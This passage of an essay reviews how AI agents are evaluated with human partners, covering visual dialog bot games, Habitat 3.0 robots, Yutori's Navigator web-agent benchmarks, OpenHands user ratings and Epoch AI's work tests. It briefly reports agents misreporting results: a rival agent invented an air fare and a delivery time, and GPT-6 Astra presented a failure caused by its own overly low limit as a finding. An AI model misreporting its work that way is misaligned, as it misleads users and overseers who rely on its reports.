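In the live games, a worker looked at the secret image and answered the bot's questions. The paper does not give the number of games, but the smallest samples that produce these percentages are 49, 49 and 48 games, with 34, 22 and 11 wins. If those were the actual numbers, the frozen-speaker bot led the conventional one by 24 points, give or take 19. The lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

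Other workers compared the bots' questions on 300 pools of four images in which every bot had found the right image. They judged the frozen-speaker bot's question more relevant than the conventional bot's in 47.8% of comparisons and less relevant in 30.2%. They found it easier to understand in 49.4% and harder in 17.9%. Against the bot with only single-question training, the results were nearly even, at 36.6% to 38.4% on relevance and 24.8% to 26.2% on clarity, so training on the game had done little or no damage to the frozen-speaker bot's English.

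The frozen-speaker bot won with a bot answerer in five of the six settings the researchers reported, including pools of animals and birds. The exception was the nine-image game, where the conventional bot came first with the bot answerer but second with people, so this result is only limited further evidence that AI-AI evaluation fails. Despite its drifting language, the conventional bot also did about twice as well with people as the bot that had never trained on the full game. Practice with a bot therefore carried over to human partners, and it seems to have carried over better when the wording stayed close to ordinary English.

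Freezing the speaker helped only a little. When the researchers let it keep learning, accuracy in bot-only games was 82% instead of 81%, and the questions became only somewhat harder to understand. The penalty during the single-question stage did more to preserve the language. Most of the improvement in guessing came from keeping track of the conversation, while better questions added about three points.

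The researchers contrasted their live result with the one from GuessWhich, but they had tested the questioner rather than the answerer. The questioner had accounted for most of the improvement in the earlier bot-only games. The person's job was also easier, because a worker who answers questions about a picture in plain view does not have to work out which of the bot's statements are false.

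## Evaluating agents with people since 2019: a shared platform, simulated homes and web agents

For every live test described so far, researchers had to build their own interface, recruit workers and keep an agent running while people talked to it. *EvalAI* (2019) presented an open-source competition platform, which Batra helped to develop, to handle this work. The paper attributed the rarity of live tests to their cost and to the infrastructure each group had to build. EvalAI connected Mechanical Turk workers to a submitted agent in real time, let them reconnect after an interruption and reran any task a worker had abandoned. In a demonstration at a 2018 computer vision conference, workers talked with visual dialog agents for ten rounds and rated them for correctness, fluency and consistency, and the ratings went straight to a leaderboard. The paper cited GuessWhich as a reason to test with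 people, though the demonstration collected opinions about an agent rather than scoring what a person and an agent achieved together, as GuessWhich had.

### Tidying a house with a robot

Batra went on to lead research on robotics and smart glasses at Meta. He was part of the team behind *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), which reported another test that scored people and agents on their joint result. Habitat simulates furnished homes. A human-shaped avatar and a robot had to move two objects to specified places in a house neither had seen before. Thirty people steered the avatar with a mouse and keyboard. Each did the task ten times alone and ten times with each of two robots, in an order that balanced out the effect of practice.

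The two robots had trained with different simulated partners. Learn-Single had trained with one avatar, which learned alongside it. Plan-Pop3 had trained with three scripted avatars, of which one moved the first object, one moved the second and one moved both. Before the human study, Puig and colleagues had also tested the robots with ten simulated partners, about two thirds of them new to each robot.

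| | Learn-Single | Plan-Pop3 |
|---|---|---|
| **With people** | | |
| Speed compared with working alone | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects the robot moved | 36% | 44% |
| Tasks finished | 100% | 100% |
| **With simulated partners** | | |
| Speed compared with working alone | 106% | 102% |
| Share of objects the robot moved | 45% | 53% |
| Tasks finished | 51% | 72% |

People needed about 1,253 simulation steps working alone, 937 with Learn-Single and 1,015 with Plan-Pop3. Both reductions are far too large to be due to chance. GuessWhich had no comparison with people working alone.

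Puig and colleagues concluded that automated tests can indicate how robots will rank with real partners. With both simulated and human partners, Learn-Single was faster and Plan-Pop3 moved more of the objects. But the evidence is thin. The difference in speed narrowly missed significance with people (p = 0.053). With simulated partners it was four points, while results varied by 34 points for Learn-Single and 15 for Plan-Pop3. With only two robots, the rankings would also agree half the time by chance. Choosing a robot by the share of tasks finished, the most obvious measure, would have led to Plan-Pop3, which was probably slower with people.

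Tests with simulated partners were much less accurate about the level of performance. Learn-Single had learned to fetch one object and leave the other to its partner. When a simulated partner went for the same object, nobody fetched the other one and the task failed. People saw what the robot was doing and took the other object, or stepped out of its way. The simulated partners therefore made the robots look less useful than they were, whereas in GuessWhich the bot teams had done better than teams that included a person. Both errors may have arisen because the stand-ins for people responded too little to their partners. QBOT hardly used the answers it received, and the simulated partners could not adapt to a robot's habits.

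None of this shows that a physical robot would help at home. In the simulated tests above, the robots had a perfect map and could grasp objects instantly. When Puig and colleagues had Plan-Pop3 carry out its skills using its own sensors, it finished 21% of tasks with the simulated partners, and the pair was slower than the avatar alone.

### Judges, graders and scripts

Batra later co-founded Yutori, a company that builds AI agents for the web, and became its chief scientist. Its first product, Scouts, monitors websites for whatever a user asks about and sends an email when it finds something. Yutori's Navigator agent operates the browser, at first only by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. *Introducing Navigator* (2025), a company post from that November, compared the agent with three rivals in several ways, so the scores can be checked against each other.

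For one comparison, Yutori and the data company Encord had people judge pairs of attempts at Scouts tasks, one by Navigator and one by a rival. The judges assessed the outcome (whether the information was correct, well sourced and helpful) separately from the process (how well the agent used the website). The preference win rate is the share of pairs in which they preferred Navigator, so a lower rate means a stronger rival. The post also gave success rates on two benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and either people or a language model decides whether an attempt succeeded. Navi-Bench, which Yutori built with the company Halluminate, has 100 tasks on five real websites and uses scripts to check attempts.

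| Rival | Navigator's win rate, outcome | Navigator's win rate, process | Online-Mind2Web, human graders | Online-Mind2Web, automatic grader | Navi-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.4% | 62.6% | 69.0% | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.6% | 66.1% | 61.0% | 47.7% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 53.4% | 52.8% | 55.0% | 59.3% | 74.2% |

On outcomes, the judges rated Claude 4.5 the strongest rival and Gemini 2.5 the weakest. Navi-Bench, which involves no people, ranks the rivals in the same order. The human-graded benchmark ranks them in exactly the opposite order, so human grading did not make it the better proxy for the judges' ranking.

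How the scores were produced probably matters more than who graded them. Yutori ran every model on Navi-Bench itself and used the same browser set-up for all the attempts its judges saw. The human-graded scores came from different sources. Gemini's came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and those for both Claude models came from Google's announcement of its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. When Yutori ran the Claude models on the same 300 tasks with the automatic grader, Claude 4.5 went from 6 points behind Claude 4.0 to almost 12 ahead. Both the grader and the set-up had changed, so the cause is uncertain, but the result supports Yutori's remark that earlier evaluations had "likely underrated" Claude 4.5.

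The agreement between Navi-Bench and the judges is suggestive at best. Three rivals can be ranked in only six orders, so a benchmark that ranked them at random would match the judges one time in six. The match also holds only for outcomes, since the judges found Claude 4.0 the weakest on process. Yutori may not have used the same Gemini model throughout. Its Navi-Bench table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the leaderboard score belongs to the Computer Use version, and the preference table identifies the model only as "Gemini 2.5".

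Yutori was also testing its own product, and it used hired judges instead of users who would rely on the answers. It did not publish the number of comparisons, and a 53.4% win rate against Claude 4.5 would rule out a tie only with roughly 830 or more. On Navi-Bench, Navigator scored 83.4%, 9 points ahead of Claude 4.5. This gap was probably wider partly because Yutori had trained Navigator on a larger set of tasks with the same kind of scripted check, an advantage it did not have in the judges' comparison.

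### Why a script can replace a judge

Navi-Bench relies on what Yutori calls the generator-verifier gap, the idea that checking a result is often easier than producing it. For example, an agent asked whether a restaurant has a table for dinner next Wednesday has to find the restaurant, set the date and time, and read the page. The checking script only has to read the selected date, time and other settings from the page's code and compare them with the correct ones. Each script works on only one website, which would be a serious weakness in an agent but is not a problem in a test. The benchmark fills in the dates when someone runs it, so "next Wednesday" is always in the future.

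The judges noticed errors that such checks could miss. In one case a rival stopped early and invented a $255 air fare, and in another it made up a delivery time. A script that looks only at the state of the page could pass an agent that opened the right page and then misreported it. Scripts also cannot replace a human partner. In GuessWhich, the result was trivial to check, but people had to ask the questions and make the guesses. This limitation matters less for Scouts, whose users mostly state a request and wait for an email.

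Online-Mind2Web soon became too easy to separate the best agents. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) announced a version of Navigator that can also run code on a web page. The benchmark's creators and a data company graded Navigator's attempts by hand and found a success rate of 97.3%, higher than Yutori's own figure of 94.5%. In a talk, *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*, Batra (2026) noted that this left eight failures in 300 tasks and said it was time to retire the benchmark.

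He also played down Navigator's lead in accuracy over Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as statistical noise. He stressed its speed and its lower cost, about 80 cents a task compared with $2.30. Yutori advertises the accuracy lead on its product page, where Navigator averages 89.7%, Opus 4.7 83.3% and GPT-5.5 79.3% over 300 tasks from an enlarged Navi-Bench and a set of simulated websites. If the tasks are independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points, so Navigator's 10.4-point lead over GPT-5.5 is probably not noise. By October 2026 the company had made a newer model, n2, its default and was promoting it with scores on automated benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0. Neither the n1.5 announcement nor the product page gives new preference win rates.

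### What users can and cannot report

In a late-2025 interview with CPO Club, Batra said people find it hard to tell what an AI product can do because they judge it as they would a person. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry can be trusted with simple arithmetic, but chatbots of the time could answer olympiad mathematics questions and still claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A product may therefore handle the example on its website and fail on a slight variation. In the prediction studies, people new to a VQA model were also too optimistic about it, but feedback on one narrow kind of question corrected much of that optimism. This is harder to achieve with an assistant that accepts any request. Yutori responded by limiting what Scouts could do. It launched as a read-only service that did not buy or book anything, so an agent that made a mistake could try again.

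Batra doubted that users' reactions could replace systematic testing. Yutori's emails have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but he called such signals too coarse, like an editor's rejection of a draft that doesn't say which part is wrong. Asking a user to choose between two versions doesn't work for a purchase, because the agent should not buy the same thing twice. He also said that "the user cannot be your QA engineer", meaning that customers will not list a product's faults for its maker. But he thought they would give feedback if it made the assistant fit their own preferences better.

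He also said that he and his colleagues ended their annual visual question answering competition, which tracked progress on the VQA dataset, in 2021, when the best systems roughly matched human accuracy. Yet in late 2025 he still considered it an open problem to count more than about ten people in a photograph, or to tell whether a distant table was taller than a nearby bookcase. He was describing the chatbots of that time, and newer models may do better. Still, counting had been part of VQA from the start, so his example shows that human-level average accuracy can reveal little about performance on a particular kind of question.

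### Two independent tests

The best evidence from outside Batra's circle comes from a study of programmers at work. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and the company OpenHands, used data from 15,000 users of OpenHands' coding agent. The software randomly assigned each new conversation a version of the agent. Versions could differ, for instance, in the language model they ran on. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, the user could rate it from one to five stars.

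Users rated only about 5% of the 36,000 sessions. To make use of the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict ratings from 15 features, such as the mood of the user's messages and whether the session ended with the code being saved to a shared project. They then estimated the average rating for each version like this:

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

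Suppose the real ratings average 4.0, and the program predicts an average of 4.1 for the rated sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. With λ = 1, the estimate falls to 3.8. λ gets smaller as the predictions become less reliable. Here the predictions correlated only weakly with real ratings (0.29), but the method still narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, which is doubtful because the users who gave ratings also wrote more messages.

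Users were about 7% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%). The difference was also significant in the real ratings alone, so the finding doesn't depend on the predictions. Yet GPT-5 had scored higher on six of seven related benchmarks. Users sent fewer messages to GPT-5 (14 on average, against 19 for Claude Sonnet 4) and sent code to a shared project in fewer of the rated sessions (45% against 61%). Chen and colleagues took this to mean that people were giving up. But GPT-5 sessions also contained fewer apparent misunderstandings and unfinished jobs. A language model had detected these problems from the users' messages, so people who gave up quietly would have given it less evidence of them.

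Chen and colleagues also reported an "anti-correlation" between benchmarks and ratings for these two models. For each of seven kinds of task, they compared the difference in users' ratings with the difference on a matching benchmark. They give the correlation as −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, but the correlation calculated from the seven pairs in that table is about +0.3. With so few points, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. For an earlier pair, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, the reported correlation was 0.66. The data therefore show that a model can lead on most benchmarks and still get lower ratings from users, but not that benchmarks and ratings are negatively correlated.

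This tests teamwork in the sense that people steered the agent, typically with about ten messages per session, and rated it on their own work. It measured their satisfaction, not what they achieved. Ratings were only slightly higher when code went to a shared project (a correlation of 0.12).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the quality of finished work instead. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues considered that a failure, because someone would still have to find and fix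 the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing.

A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which topped Epoch's index of combined benchmarks. A model could therefore lead on benchmarks and still produce work that needed correction. The choice of tasks probably contributed to this result, because Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try.

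Epoch's graders judged what the models had produced alone, so an employer can't tell from the scores whether a person who starts from a 65% draft finishes sooner than one who starts from nothing. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson have proposed "centaur evaluations", which would address that question by comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and by counting the minutes of human time each result takes. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* outlines the proposal.
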